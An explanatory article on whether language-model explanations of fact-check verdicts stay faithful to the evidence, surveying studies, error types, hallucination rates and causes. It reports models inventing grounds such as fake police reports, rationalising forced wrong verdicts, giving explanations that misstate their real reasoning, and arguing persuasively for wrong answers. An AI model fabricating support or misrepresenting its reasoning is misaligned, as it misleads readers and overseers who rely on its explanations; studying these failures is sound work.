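# Unfaithful explanations of verdicts by prompted language models, and whether multi-agent refinement makes them more faithful

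## What it means for an explanation of a verdict to be faithful

Automated fact-checking software tries to do some of a fact-checking journalist's work. It takes a claim, finds relevant evidence, reaches a verdict such as "true", "false" or "half-true", and explains why the evidence leads to that verdict. For a long time researchers worked mostly on the verdict. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue whatever text they receive, changed the explanation step, because anyone can now ask one for an explanation and get a fluent paragraph in seconds. But the paragraph may contain things that are not in the evidence. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful, and since about 2023 several groups have tried to repair them by having one or more models criticise and rewrite the draft. Whether the repair works depends a good deal on what "faithful" means,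 and the literature uses the word in two senses that are easy to confuse.

### One claim and its evidence

On 19 November 2019, a Facebook post attributed a list of complaints about American government to the comedian Jeff Foxworthy. The complaints share the punchline that you might live in a country "founded by geniuses but is run by idiots". A reporter for the fact-checking outlet PolitiFact searched online and found no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list, but did find web forum users who credited someone named Fritz Edmunds. In 2013, the fact-checking site Snopes had named Edmunds as the apparent original compiler, citing a post on his blog in which he warned that some of the ideas came from an email. PolitiFact rated the claim that Foxworthy wrote the list false.

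The claim later became one of 500 in PolitiHop, the dataset that Ostrowski, Arora and colleagues introduced in *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020). Their annotators went through PolitiFact articles, picked out sets of sentences that were enough to settle each claim, and labelled the claim true, false or half-true. "Multi-hop" means that the reader usually has to combine several sentences to reach the verdict. Only 24.8% of PolitiHop claims need just one sentence, compared with 83.2% in FEVER, an older dataset of claims written from Wikipedia. No single sentence settles the Foxworthy claim. The failed search removes the reason to believe in one author, and the forum posts and the Snopes finding point to another.

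Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Produce Faithful Explanations For Fact-checking?*, used the Foxworthy claim as their illustration, and their letters are convenient:

- C, the claim: Jeff Foxworthy wrote the "run by idiots" list.
- S, the evidence (S for "source"): the text of PolitiFact's article, or sentences from it.
- L, the verdict (L for "label"): false.
- E, the explanation: a few sentences on why S leads to L.

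The task is to produce E = M(C, S, L), where M is a language model and C, S and L are its inputs. In the simplest version, zero-shot prompting, M gets an instruction and the three inputs, with no worked examples and no further training.

### Faithful to the evidence

Kim and colleagues define faithfulness as factual consistency between the explanation and the given evidence. One can make that a little sharper. Split E into its separate statements e₁, …, eₙ. Then E is faithful to the evidence if and only if

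S ⊨ eᵢ for every i,

where "S ⊨ e" means that a careful reader of S, with nothing else to go on, would accept e. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, turned much the same question into a procedure for human annotators, who judge whether identified sources support what a model wrote.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucination as a stretch of text that the source does not support, a definition that exempts paraphrase and inference. It divides hallucinations into intrinsic ones, which misrepresent something in the source ("forum users credited Fritz Foxworthy"), and extrinsic ones, which add something absent from it ("forum users credited Elon Musk"). Both examples come from the error typology of Kim and colleagues, which refines this division.

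Real cases are often less blatant than the Elon Musk example. The statement "Fritz Edmunds wrote the list" slightly overstates the evidence in S, where some forum users credit him and Snopes calls him the apparent compiler of material that came partly from an email. The statement "Foxworthy did not write the list" is harder to judge because Kim and colleagues print the evidence in two versions, a short excerpt and a nearly full text. The longer version supports the statement with the words "falsely attributed to comedian Jeff Foxworthy". The excerpt mentions only a failed search for evidence that he wrote the list, which is weaker than finding that he did not. Whether the statement is faithful therefore depends on how much of the article was in the prompt.

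Longer explanations are also less likely to be faithful under this definition, since one bad statement makes the whole explanation unfaithful. If a model gets each statement right 95% of the time, independently, an explanation of eight statements has a probability of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66, of being faithful. The same model can therefore look quite different depending on whether we count errors or report the percentage of fully faithful explanations.

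Faithfulness to the evidence has several neighbours, and an explanation can pass one test while it fails another.

People most often confuse faithfulness with truth. The sentence "Foxworthy's brother confirmed that Jeff did not write the list" is true, and Snopes got the confirmation from the brother, Jay. But S doesn't mention a brother, so the sentence is unfaithful. The same applies to the denial by Foxworthy's publicist, which appeared in Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2020), a year after the PolitiFact article. An explanation can also be faithful but inaccurate. PolitiFact quotes Edmunds's disclaimer as mentioning an email without "a copyright", but the Snopes page has "any copyright", so an explanation that copies PolitiFact's wording is faithful to S but slightly misquotes Snopes. *FaithBench* (2024), a collection of hallucinated summaries, gives a starker example: if a passage states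 that water has a smell, a summary that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though water is odourless. Usage has settled on this distinction, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) still reserves "factuality" for consistency with world knowledge and "faithfulness" for alignment with a given source.

Maynez and colleagues thought it acceptable to add true facts that aren't in the source, at least in news summaries, where background knowledge can improve the summary, though they noted that researchers disagreed. They also found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations (additions the source doesn't support) in their sample were wrong. Their systems are now old, and that rate will not carry over to current ones. Fact-checking has reason to be strict whatever the rate, because people who doubt an explanation can go back to the evidence,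 but they can't check a fact there if the evidence doesn't mention it.

Plausibility, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* as how convincing an explanation is to people, does not guarantee faithfulness. "Reporters went through Foxworthy's recorded routines and found no trace of the list" is plausible because reporters do such things, but S mentions only an online search. Internal coherence does not guarantee faithfulness either. Kotonya and Toni (2020), in *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking for Public Health Claims*, proposed three formal tests for an explanation: every sentence entails the claim, no sentence contradicts the claim, and no two sentences contradict each other. (They make an allowance for false claims, which a good explanation will contradict.) None of these tests compares the explanation with S, so a well-made invention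 can pass all three.

Faithfulness can conflict with completeness. "PolitiFact found no credible evidence that Foxworthy wrote the list" is faithful, but it omits Edmunds, a major part of the story. In *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), readers ranked explanations on "coverage", which means that nothing important to the fact check is missing. A reviser can always make an explanation more faithful by deleting whatever looks doubtful, but an explanation with no statements is trivially faithful and useless. Some measures combine faithfulness and completeness. When Kim and colleagues had a language model score explanations for faithfulness, they told it to penalise the omission of crucial details as well as inaccuracy, so a low score could mean either fault.

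Finally, the verdict can be correct while the explanation is unfaithful, as in "The claim is false because Elon Musk wrote the list." An explanation can also be faithful while the verdict is wrong, if the evidence is bad. Snopes reproduces the list as it circulated by email in 2013, under a line attributing it to Foxworthy. If S were only that email, an explanation saying that the email attributes the list to Foxworthy would be faithful, but a verdict of "true" based on it would be wrong. Faithfulness to the evidence is a relation between E and S, so it doesn't guarantee a correct verdict when S is poor.

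### Faithful to the model's reasoning

In the second sense, which Jacovi and Goldberg use, an explanation is faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be faithful even if the model's reasons were bad. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness in text generation generally, where it means that the input supports the output, from faithfulness in work on reasoning, where it means that the explanation reflects what produced the answer.

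People can judge the first kind by reading E against S, but they cannot judge the second by reading. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They want human ratings kept out of such evaluations because a rating measures plausibility. Researchers instead intervene, for example by changing a part of the input that the explanation cites and checking whether the answer changes.

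An explanation can be faithful to the evidence without being faithful to the model's reasoning, and vice versa. Suppose a model receives C and S and has to choose the verdict itself. It saw the 2013 Snopes article in training and answers "false" from memory, then writes that forum users credit Fritz Edmunds, because S says so. That statement is faithful to S, but if the model presents it as the reason for the verdict, the explanation is unfaithful to the model's reasoning. If the model instead writes that the claim is false because Foxworthy's brother denied it, and its memory of that denial did produce the answer, the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning but unfaithful to S. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) also points out that an explanation may faithfully reflect the reasoning behind an incorrect prediction.

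The first of these two cases is probably common. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, studied models that receive retrieved documents and cite them in their answers. In their example, a model asked for Germany's capital may take "Berlin" from document 1 and cite it, or it may answer from its training and cite document 1 because the document contains the same answer. The output is identical in both cases. They count a citation as faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, and they found that up to 57% of citations lacked that causal link. They call the first condition "correctness", so a citation they describe as correct but unfaithful would count as faithful to the evidence. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) concludes that telling the two cases apart requires looking inside the model.

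Much of this difficulty disappears when somebody else supplies the verdict. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the verdict L came from PolitiHop and went into the prompt with C and S. PolitiFact, not the model, decided that the Foxworthy claim was false. Since the model made no decision for the explanation E to describe, E can only be judged on whether it is faithful to the evidence. *REFLEX* (Kong, Gao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the same two senses of faithfulness and places the work of Kim and colleagues under faithfulness to the evidence. In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), by contrast, a model was given a claim and evidence and produced both the verdict and the explanation, so one can ask whether the explanation is faithful to the evidence and also whether it is faithful to the model's decision.

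A model that is given a verdict has to explain it even if it is wrong. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) tested this on real-world claims by fixing an incorrect verdict in the output and letting the model fill in the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the model wrote a justification that supported the correct verdict instead. In the other 56% it rationalised the error, mostly through bad logic (37%) and sometimes by inventing facts that were not in the evidence (13%). For example, one claim included the date on which Amy Coney Barrett joined the US Supreme Court, but the evidence contained only the fact that the Senate had confirmed her. When made to call the claim refuted, the model wrote that the date was incorrect and supplied another one. The model, LLaDA-8B, is small and unusual in that it fills in a whole text over repeated passes, so the percentages may not transfer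 to ordinary chat models. They also don't estimate how often this happens with PolitiFact's verdicts, which are mostly right. But they do show that requiring a model to justify L can make E diverge from S.

### From extracted sentences to a loop of revisions

Explanations of this kind predate prompting. Atanasova and colleagues, who presented theirs as the first study of generating them, trained a model to pick four sentences from a fact-checker's write-up, which averaged 39 sentences. Copied sentences can hardly add anything to the source, but they can miss the point. For a half-true claim about mortgage relief, one version of the system mostly picked sentences that repeated the politician's own figures. Kotonya and Toni used 11,832 health claims with explanations by journalists to train a summariser that wrote new sentences, but this freedom made the explanations less accurate and less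 coherent. For a claim about Obamacare, it produced "It's not the same age limit on medicare coverage." *Benchmarking the Generation of Fact Checking Explanations* (2023) combined the two approaches, extracting sentences to shorten the article and then rewriting them with a summariser. By the time of *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (2024), researchers were generating explanations without any human-written ones to learn from.

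Prompting also made it easy to ask for a second attempt. Most proposed repairs use the same loop. A single model may do every step (self-refinement), or several prompted instances of a model, called agents, may divide the steps among them (multi-agent refinement). A model first drafts E from C, S and L. A critic then compares the draft with S and writes a critique listing errors and how to fix them. A reviser rewrites the draft using the critique, and the cycle may repeat until the critic finds no more errors or the allotted rounds run out.

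## How often explanations from a single prompt depart from the evidence

The case for repeated criticism and revision depends on how often the first draft is wrong. Measuring this is slow because people must check the explanations against the evidence, so samples tend to be small. In February 2024, Kim and colleagues presented what they described as the first study of the question for language models. Annotators read 20 explanations for each method tested. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the explanations for PolitiHop claims, with the evidence and the correct verdict in the prompt. With zero-shot prompting, 16 of the 20 explanations contained at least one error. The well-known figure that 80% of such explanations contain hallucinated details comes from this result and needs qualification.

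### Nine kinds of error

The annotators worked from a list of nine error types. Kim and colleagues illustrate each with a sentence about the Foxworthy claim, paraphrased here.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic entity | The explanation garbles a name, number or date from the evidence | Forum users credited Fritz Foxworthy. |
| Extrinsic entity | It adds a name, number or date | Forum users credited Elon Musk. |
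| Intrinsic event | It misreports an event | Reporters found no sign that forum users credited Edmunds. |
| Extrinsic event | It adds an event | Foxworthy found that Edmunds made the redneck jokes. |
| Intrinsic noun phrase | It attaches a description from the evidence to the wrong thing | The original forum user credited Edmunds. |
| Extrinsic noun phrase | It invents a description | A mysterious forum user credited Edmunds. |
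| Reasoning coherence | The steps don't hang together or barely support the verdict | While searching online, they found no credible evidence that he wrote this list that touches on abortion. |
| Overgeneralisation | The conclusion goes beyond the evidence | Edmunds spread the rumour and put the blame on Foxworthy. |
| Irrelevant evidence | The explanation includes material that has no bearing on the claim | Foxworthy is famous for his redneck jokes. |

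The entity, event and noun-phrase errors extend the older division between misrepresenting the source and adding to it. In the "original forum user" example, PolitiFact's article contains the word "original" but uses it to describe Edmunds as the compiler of the list. Kim and colleagues added the other three types for fact-checking, and these are less clearly failures of faithfulness to the evidence. PolitiFact's article mentions Foxworthy's redneck jokes in almost the same words as the example of irrelevant evidence, and it contains nearly all of the sentence about the online search. Both statements are therefore faithful to the evidence, and an annotator who marks them as errors is objecting to their relevance or logic.

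The 80% therefore includes every explanation in which annotators found any of the nine types of error, not only hallucinated details. Even a true and well-supported aside about redneck jokes counted. The zero-shot explanations had 25 errors, but Kim and colleagues don't say how many were of each type, so the share of explanations with an unsupported statement could be much lower than 80%.

Identifying overgeneralisation also depends heavily on the annotator's judgement. GPT-3.5-Turbo's draft on the Foxworthy claim said "There is no credible evidence" that Foxworthy was the author, whereas PolitiFact had written only that its reporter couldn't find any. A strict reader could mark that sentence as an error, but most people would accept it.

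### How firm the 80% is

Kim and colleagues recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Applicants had to live in the United Kingdom, Canada or the United States and have at least 10,000 approved tasks, with an approval rate of 99% or more. They then took two tests, each on an explanation the researchers had already annotated. The four people whose answers closely matched the researchers' annotations went through each explanation sentence by sentence and marked the error types they found.

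To check the quality of the work, Kim and colleagues compared each annotator with one of the authors and computed Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of judgements on which two people agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. The result was 0.69, which is respectable, but the researchers had kept only people who annotated as they did. The figure shows that the four annotators could apply the authors' reading of the nine types. It says much less about whether other careful readers would find the same errors.

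The sample is also small. If we treat the 20 claims as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval around 16 out of 20 runs from about 58% to 92% (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples). The interval doesn't account for the wording of the prompt, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how sensitive their results were to it.

They also tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before giving the final explanation. Only one of those 20 explanations (5%) was faithful, and the annotators counted 42 errors. The difference between four faithful explanations and one could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, p of about 0.34). The difference between 25 and 42 errors is harder to attribute to chance, but errors may cluster in a few bad explanations, and longer explanations have more room for errors. Kim and colleagues don't report lengths,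 so their data can't show whether the chain-of-thought explanations were worse or just longer. Even their proposed multi-agent method produced only 30% faithful explanations.

This experiment has no human baseline. The annotators did not mark any explanations by journalists, so we don't know how many of those would have passed the nine-type test. *RW-Post* (2025), on fact-checking social media posts that combine text and images, at least shows that good explanations can pass a broadly similar test. Three annotators rated explanations for 40 posts, without knowing where each came from, for unsupported inferences, misused or invented evidence, and how well the explanation justified the verdict. The dataset's own reference explanations scored between 0.94 and 1.00, where 1 is best. These scores are average ratings on a three-level scale, so they can't be converted into a percentage of faithful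 explanations.

### Flawed explanations and wrong verdicts

Kim and colleagues told the model the correct verdict, but in *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had models decide for themselves, on a far larger scale, using Chinese rumours and genuine news. Eleven models, including GPT-4o and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, each judged 2,000 claims and explained their verdicts. Ten master's students compared the 22,000 explanations with evidence from Chinese fact-checking sites and other official sources. Two students labelled each explanation independently, and a third settled disagreements. The students' agreement was 0.76 by Fleiss' kappa, which can measure agreement among more than two annotators.

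The students found flaws in 4,891 explanations, or 22%. This is lower than the 80%, but the two figures aren't comparable because the models in this study never saw the evidence. Guo and colleagues wanted to test what the models already knew, so their prompt contained the claim, its date and two worked examples, and asked for five reasons before the verdict. The students were therefore in effect checking whether the explanations were true and useful, rather than whether they were faithful to the evidence.

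The most common flaw was made-up grounds for the verdict, which appeared in 1,703 cases (35% of the flawed explanations). One claim, for example, concerned a butcher in Jilin Province who had supposedly killed 12 people over a land dispute. A model called the story true and cited a police report and confirmation from the local government, but the police had investigated and found that no such case had occurred. Another 1,340 explanations got real facts wrong. The students also counted 451 explanations as flawed for a milder problem, being too vague or cautious to be useful.

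Guo and colleagues report that 91.2% of results with a wrong verdict had flawed explanations, against 8.8% of results with a correct one, but this misstates their data. Of the 4,891 flawed explanations, 4,463 (91.2%) accompanied a wrong verdict and 428 (8.8%) accompanied a correct one. The percentages are therefore shares of the flawed explanations, not the rates at which wrong and correct verdicts come with flawed explanations.

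To calculate how often right and wrong verdicts came with flawed explanations, we need the number of each among the 22,000, which Guo and colleagues don't report. We can make a rough estimate from the whole dataset, where the same eleven models, with a similar prompt, averaged about 74% accuracy on claims from after their training data ended and 81% on older claims. If 75% of the 22,000 verdicts were right, about 81% of the wrong verdicts came with a flawed explanation, compared with under 3% of the right ones. The true contrast is probably even sharper than the misstated one. Some of it is unavoidable, since a model that calls a false story true can hardly give accurate reasons for doing so. But it also means that a study of only the explanations with correct verdicts will find far fewer flaws.

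In the same study, Guo and colleagues reworded 200 claims on which GPT-4o had fabricated facts. When they changed each claim to say that the event had not happened, GPT-4o still fabricated facts in 93% of its responses, and 57% of its explanations changed position to agree with the new wording. When they turned the claims into questions, the fabrication rate fell to 14%. The claims were selected because GPT-4o had failed on them, so some improvement on a second try would not be surprising, but the 93% rate for the negated claims suggests that a second try alone made little difference. Since wording can affect the results this much, Kim and colleagues' failure to test different prompts looks like a serious gap.

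### Newer models with the study in front of them

*Beyond Verdicts*, from August 2026, is closer to our setting because the models had the evidence and were much newer: OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Qwen3-32B. Each of the 84 claims was false and misrepresented a real biomedical study. Experts at the fact-checking site Health Feedback had reviewed every claim and explained how it misused the study. In the main test, the model received the full study with detailed instructions, chose a verdict and justified it.

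The analysis breaks each explanation into separate arguments. GPT-5 copied out the sentences that describe the study, those that give its findings, and each one that points out where the claim goes wrong. It then labelled the fallacy involved, such as a hasty generalisation. The paper calls one fallacy with its supporting sentences a sub-graph, which is roughly one line of argument. An explanation can contain several.

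Three language models first compared each argument with those in the expert review. Arguments that matched needed no further check. For the rest, GPT-5 wrote five questions about each component of the argument and answered them twice, once from the component and once from the full study. One of the paper's authors compared the answers and flagged components where they differed. The same author then searched the study again for support for the flagged components. An argument counted as ungrounded if any component still lacked support.

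| Model | Arguments | Ungrounded before the second look | Ungrounded after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 158 | 29 (18%) | 10 (6.3%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 127 | 51 (40%) | 11 (8.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 16 (19%) | 5 (6.0%) |

The final figures are low, and the differences between the models are too small to rank them. The earlier figures, which follow from the percentages in the paper, are much higher, so the author's review removed about two thirds or more of the failures for every model. (The paper's text puts the effect at 5 to 19 percentage points, but its results show 12 to 31.5.) *Beyond Verdicts* explains that the automatic questions were often too generic or didn't match the level of detail in the study, and many of the first flags were probably false alarms. But the author worked alone and knew which model had written each explanation. The review also covered only the components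 that had failed, so it could only lower the failure rate.

There are two more reasons to treat 6% to 9% as a minimum. First, arguments that matched the expert review were not checked for grounding, even though the matching rule accepted pairs that differed in some important information. Second, the analysis included only explanations with the right verdict. GPT-5 called the claims incorrect in 74.6% of its runs, Qwen3-32B in 73.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 in 44.6%. The analysis therefore left out the 38.6% of Claude's runs that endorsed the false claim, and if the pattern in the Chinese study holds here, those runs had the worst explanations.

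A correct verdict did not show that the model had used the study well. Every claim was false, so a model that tends to answer "incorrect" will do well on this test without reading anything. With no study in the prompt, GPT-5 called 84.9% of the claims incorrect, a higher rate than with the study. The instructions also made a large difference. With the full study but only a short prompt, GPT-5's rate was 32.5%.

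The three language models judged that another 12% of GPT-5's arguments were grounded in the study but not relevant or sufficient enough to justify the verdict. Counting this weak reasoning as well as missing support, as the typology of Kim and colleagues does, raises GPT-5's share of rejected arguments from 6% to about 18%. The total was 19.7% for Qwen3-32B and 13.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The models that judged the arguments were the same ones that had written the explanations, which is not ideal.

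### Which rates can be compared

Only benchmarks scored by software offer larger samples of responses from well-known models. Their scores call for caution, because GPT-4 Turbo gave nearly full marks to the kind of explanations in which Kim and colleagues' annotators found errors. The benchmarks also cover summaries and answers to questions about documents, not explanations of verdicts.

The FACTS Grounding test gives a model a document and a request that it has to answer from that document. In the original version, three judge models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) scored responses to 1,719 such examples (Google DeepMind, 2024). The judges first rejected responses that failed to address the request properly, then checked whether the document supported the remaining responses, so a response can fail even if the document supports every statement in it.

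*The FACTS Leaderboard*, published in December 2025, reports grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus, with margins of error of 2 to 3.3 points. The scores are comparable because the models took the same test. Gemini 3 Pro did much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at answering from memory and from web searches, but worse at staying within a supplied document, so we can't assume that a model with more knowledge and better search will make fewer unsupported statements. All four models now have successors, so the scores don't describe the newest models.

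A model's failure rate can vary widely from one test to another. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports hallucination rates from a language model that judges each response with the help of human-annotated examples. The rate was 6.65% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11.94% for GPT-4.1. On FACTS Grounding, their failure rates were about four times as high, at 25.8% and 54.4%, though GPT-4.1 did much worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro on both tests.

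Differences in the unit counted make the rates just as hard to compare. Vectara, a company that ranks models by how often their summaries contain hallucinations, counts a whole summary as hallucinated if its checking model scores it below 0.5 for consistency with the source. *Beyond Verdicts* counts arguments, while Kim and colleagues count whole explanations. If each explanation contains eight independent statements, as in the earlier example, an 80% rate of faulty explanations means an error rate of only about 18% per statement. The choice of unit can therefore account for much of the gap between 80% and 6%.

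We can partly compare GPT-5 with GPT-3.5-Turbo by estimating the share of GPT-5's explanations that contained ungrounded arguments. GPT-5 gave the right verdict in 74.6% of its runs on 84 claims, so it was right at least once on 63 or more of them, and *Beyond Verdicts* analysed one explanation for each such claim. Its ten ungrounded arguments therefore affected at most ten explanations, or about 16%. With the flags from before the second look, the maximum is 29 of 63, or 46%. The same calculation for Qwen3-32B gives a maximum of 18% after the second look and 82% before it, so one reader's strictness could be enough to move a model from a rate near GPT-3.5-Turbo's to a fairly low one.

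GPT-5 probably writes more faithful explanations than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but we can't tell from these numbers how much more faithful they are. The claims, instructions and definition of an error changed along with the model, and the count included GPT-5's explanations only when its verdict was right. A fair comparison would have the same annotators judge both models' explanations of the same claims, with the same evidence and verdicts.

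## Why models write explanations the evidence does not support

A model that explains a verdict usually has the evidence in its prompt, so its errors can't all come from a lack of information. The survey *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (2024) uses the term "verification hallucination" for a correct verdict backed by bad reasoning or invented evidence. It describes hallucinated reasoning as common even when the model has the evidence. Researchers have proposed several causes, but their experiments used different tasks and models, so the results don't show how much each cause contributes.

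### Rewards for guessing

Language models first learn to predict text from a huge corpus (pretraining), and developers then adjust them to be more useful and accurate (post-training). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining leads models to produce plausible falsehoods even if the corpus contains no errors, and that the usual tests then reward guessing. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

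Their argument compares writing a response with the easier task of judging whether a given response is valid. Suppose that half of the responses to be judged come from the training text, which we assume is error-free, and half are errors picked at random. We can use the language model as the judge by accepting every response to which it assigns a probability above some threshold. Let v be the largest number of valid responses that any prompt has and w the smallest number of erroneous ones, and set the threshold at 1/w. If err_iiv ("is it valid?") is the share of responses that this judge gets wrong, and err is the probability that the model writes an error itself, then

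err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − v/w − δ.

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the accepted responses and their total probability in the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is small after pretraining, since otherwise the model could predict the text better by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof is short if there is only one prompt. The model gives each error that the judge accepts a probability above 1/w, so the share of errors the judge accepts can't exceed the probability that the model writes one of them. If the judge rejects valid responses that make up a share q of the training text, the model must put a probability of q, give or take δ, on responses below the threshold. At most v of these are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/w, so valid responses account for no more than v/w, and errors must make up the rest. Adding the two parts gives the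 inequality, with a factor of 2 because errors and valid responses each make up half of the test.

Birthdays fit this argument well because there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, which makes v/w tiny, and no pattern lets a model work out a date it has never seen. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate on such arbitrary facts should be at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and Vempala had proved a version without prompts or "I don't know" answers in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

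We can apply the inequality to explanations of verdicts by treating the claim, evidence and verdict as the prompt and counting an explanation as an error if S fails to support any statement in it. The inequality still holds, but it may not tell us much. Anyone who reads S carefully can tell a supported statement from an unsupported one, so a model that reads well could have an err_iiv near zero, and then the inequality allows it to make no errors. The result about facts that appear once doesn't carry over, because it assumes that the right answer is random and unrelated to the prompt. Free text also has many valid wordings, so v/w may no longer be tiny. Finally, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which, unlike chat models, have had no post-training.

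The part of the theory about models that are bad at a task does carry over. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, although the prompt contained the word. Models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, counted correctly. By analogy, a model misreads S because it is bad at reading, and a better model should misread less. But the theory doesn't predict which sentences in a fact-check a model will misread.

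The assumption that the training text is free of errors is also doubtful here. People who explain a fact-check often add background that isn't in the evidence they quote, and a model trained on their explanations may learn to do the same even if it reads S perfectly. Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates when the training text is imperfect.

Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading is easier to apply here. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing can raise the score but never lower it. They found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90%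 confident.

They note that the same incentive exists for models that can search for documents, because guessing is still rewarded when the search doesn't settle the question. An instruction to explain why a claim is false creates a similar problem, since it gives the model no obvious way to answer that the evidence doesn't show the claim is false. By contrast, *EVADE* (2025), which studies pairs of sentences and the logical relation between them, asked the model to explain a given relation but allowed it to offer no explanation if it thought the relation was false.

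Kalai and colleagues have shown that guessing raises scores, but not how much hallucination this incentive causes, because they did not train models under different scoring rules and compare them. The incentive also depends on the test, since an invented detail loses points if developers score explanations against S.

### Arguing for a verdict that is already fixed

When the prompt includes the verdict L, the model has to find reasons for it, even where S is too thin to establish it.

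Models can argue for wrong answers. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, asked GPT-4, Claude and GPT-3.5-Turbo to convince readers of the second-best answers to 500 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Crowdworkers rated how convincing each answer was as 1, 3 or 5, before and after reading the explanation. The average rose from 2.96 to 3.53 for GPT-4, but by only 0.06 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. These ratings are noisy, since the averages before reading ranged from 2.96 to 3.74 even though the answers were the same for all three models. That gap is larger than any of the gains.

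Ajwani and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to label the methods of persuasion in the explanations. It labelled 67% to 79% of them as using evidence selectively. In a second task, about whether one sentence follows from another, it labelled 92% to 95% as reframing the question. For example, GPT-4 had to argue that a sentence about two boys throwing pebbles did not follow from a longer description of the same scene. It wrote that the sentence was "accurate but not a comprehensive summary", which is true but irrelevant to whether the sentence follows. The crowdworkers rated GPT-4's explanations of the everyday questions 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness, so it could argue for a wrong answer without inventing much. But the prompts told the models to convince people that the answer was "definitely correct", so an ordinary request for an explanation may produce fewer of these tactics.

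Devasier's experiment with forced wrong verdicts also supports this, as bad logic was more common in it than invented facts. One claim was that the United Nations had removed Jammu and Kashmir from a list of unresolved disputes. According to the evidence, the region had never been on the Security Council's agenda. When forced to give the verdict "true", the model wrote that the dispute's absence from the agenda indicated its removal. The premise comes from the evidence, but the conclusion doesn't follow. The test forced only wrong verdicts, so we don't know how many of the invented facts would also have appeared with the right ones.

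Giving a model the correct verdict may reduce hallucinations. In *Explainable Fact-Checking with LLMs*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Bordea (2025) had four small models explain 500 claims, once with the correct label in the prompt and once without it. The models hallucinated more often without the label. This is weak evidence, because Bordea gives no counts of hallucinations and the same small models produced the faithfulness scores. The task also differed, since models without the label had to choose one themselves and often chose wrongly. When Bordea supplied the opposite label, the models tried to justify that too. These results suggest that supplying a verdict does harm mainly when the evidence doesn't support it.

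Asking for the explanation before the verdict may not avoid the problem. In Devasier's tests, this changed accuracy by less than three points for each of three models, and one of them got slightly worse. *FaithLens* (2025), on detecting hallucinations, likewise reports little or no effect on predictions. Devasier could also watch LLaDA-8B fill in its text. Even when the prompt asked for the justification first, the model settled on a verdict in the first few steps, so a verdict can be fixed early without anyone supplying it.

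The order of rationale and answer matters more in some settings. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, asking for a rationale first changed between one-fifth and more than one-third of the models' choices. Housing choices have no correct answer in the evidence, so a rationale may influence them more. Changes to individual answers can also go unnoticed when only accuracy is measured, because accuracy stays the same if as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

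*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) reports a more controlled test of LLM judges, which are models prompted to score or compare texts. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each compared two summaries of a document and explained their preference. In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same model, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers changed only the labels between conditions. They showed either no labels, labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to an older extraction program, the same labels swapped, or an official-looking badge that carried no information.

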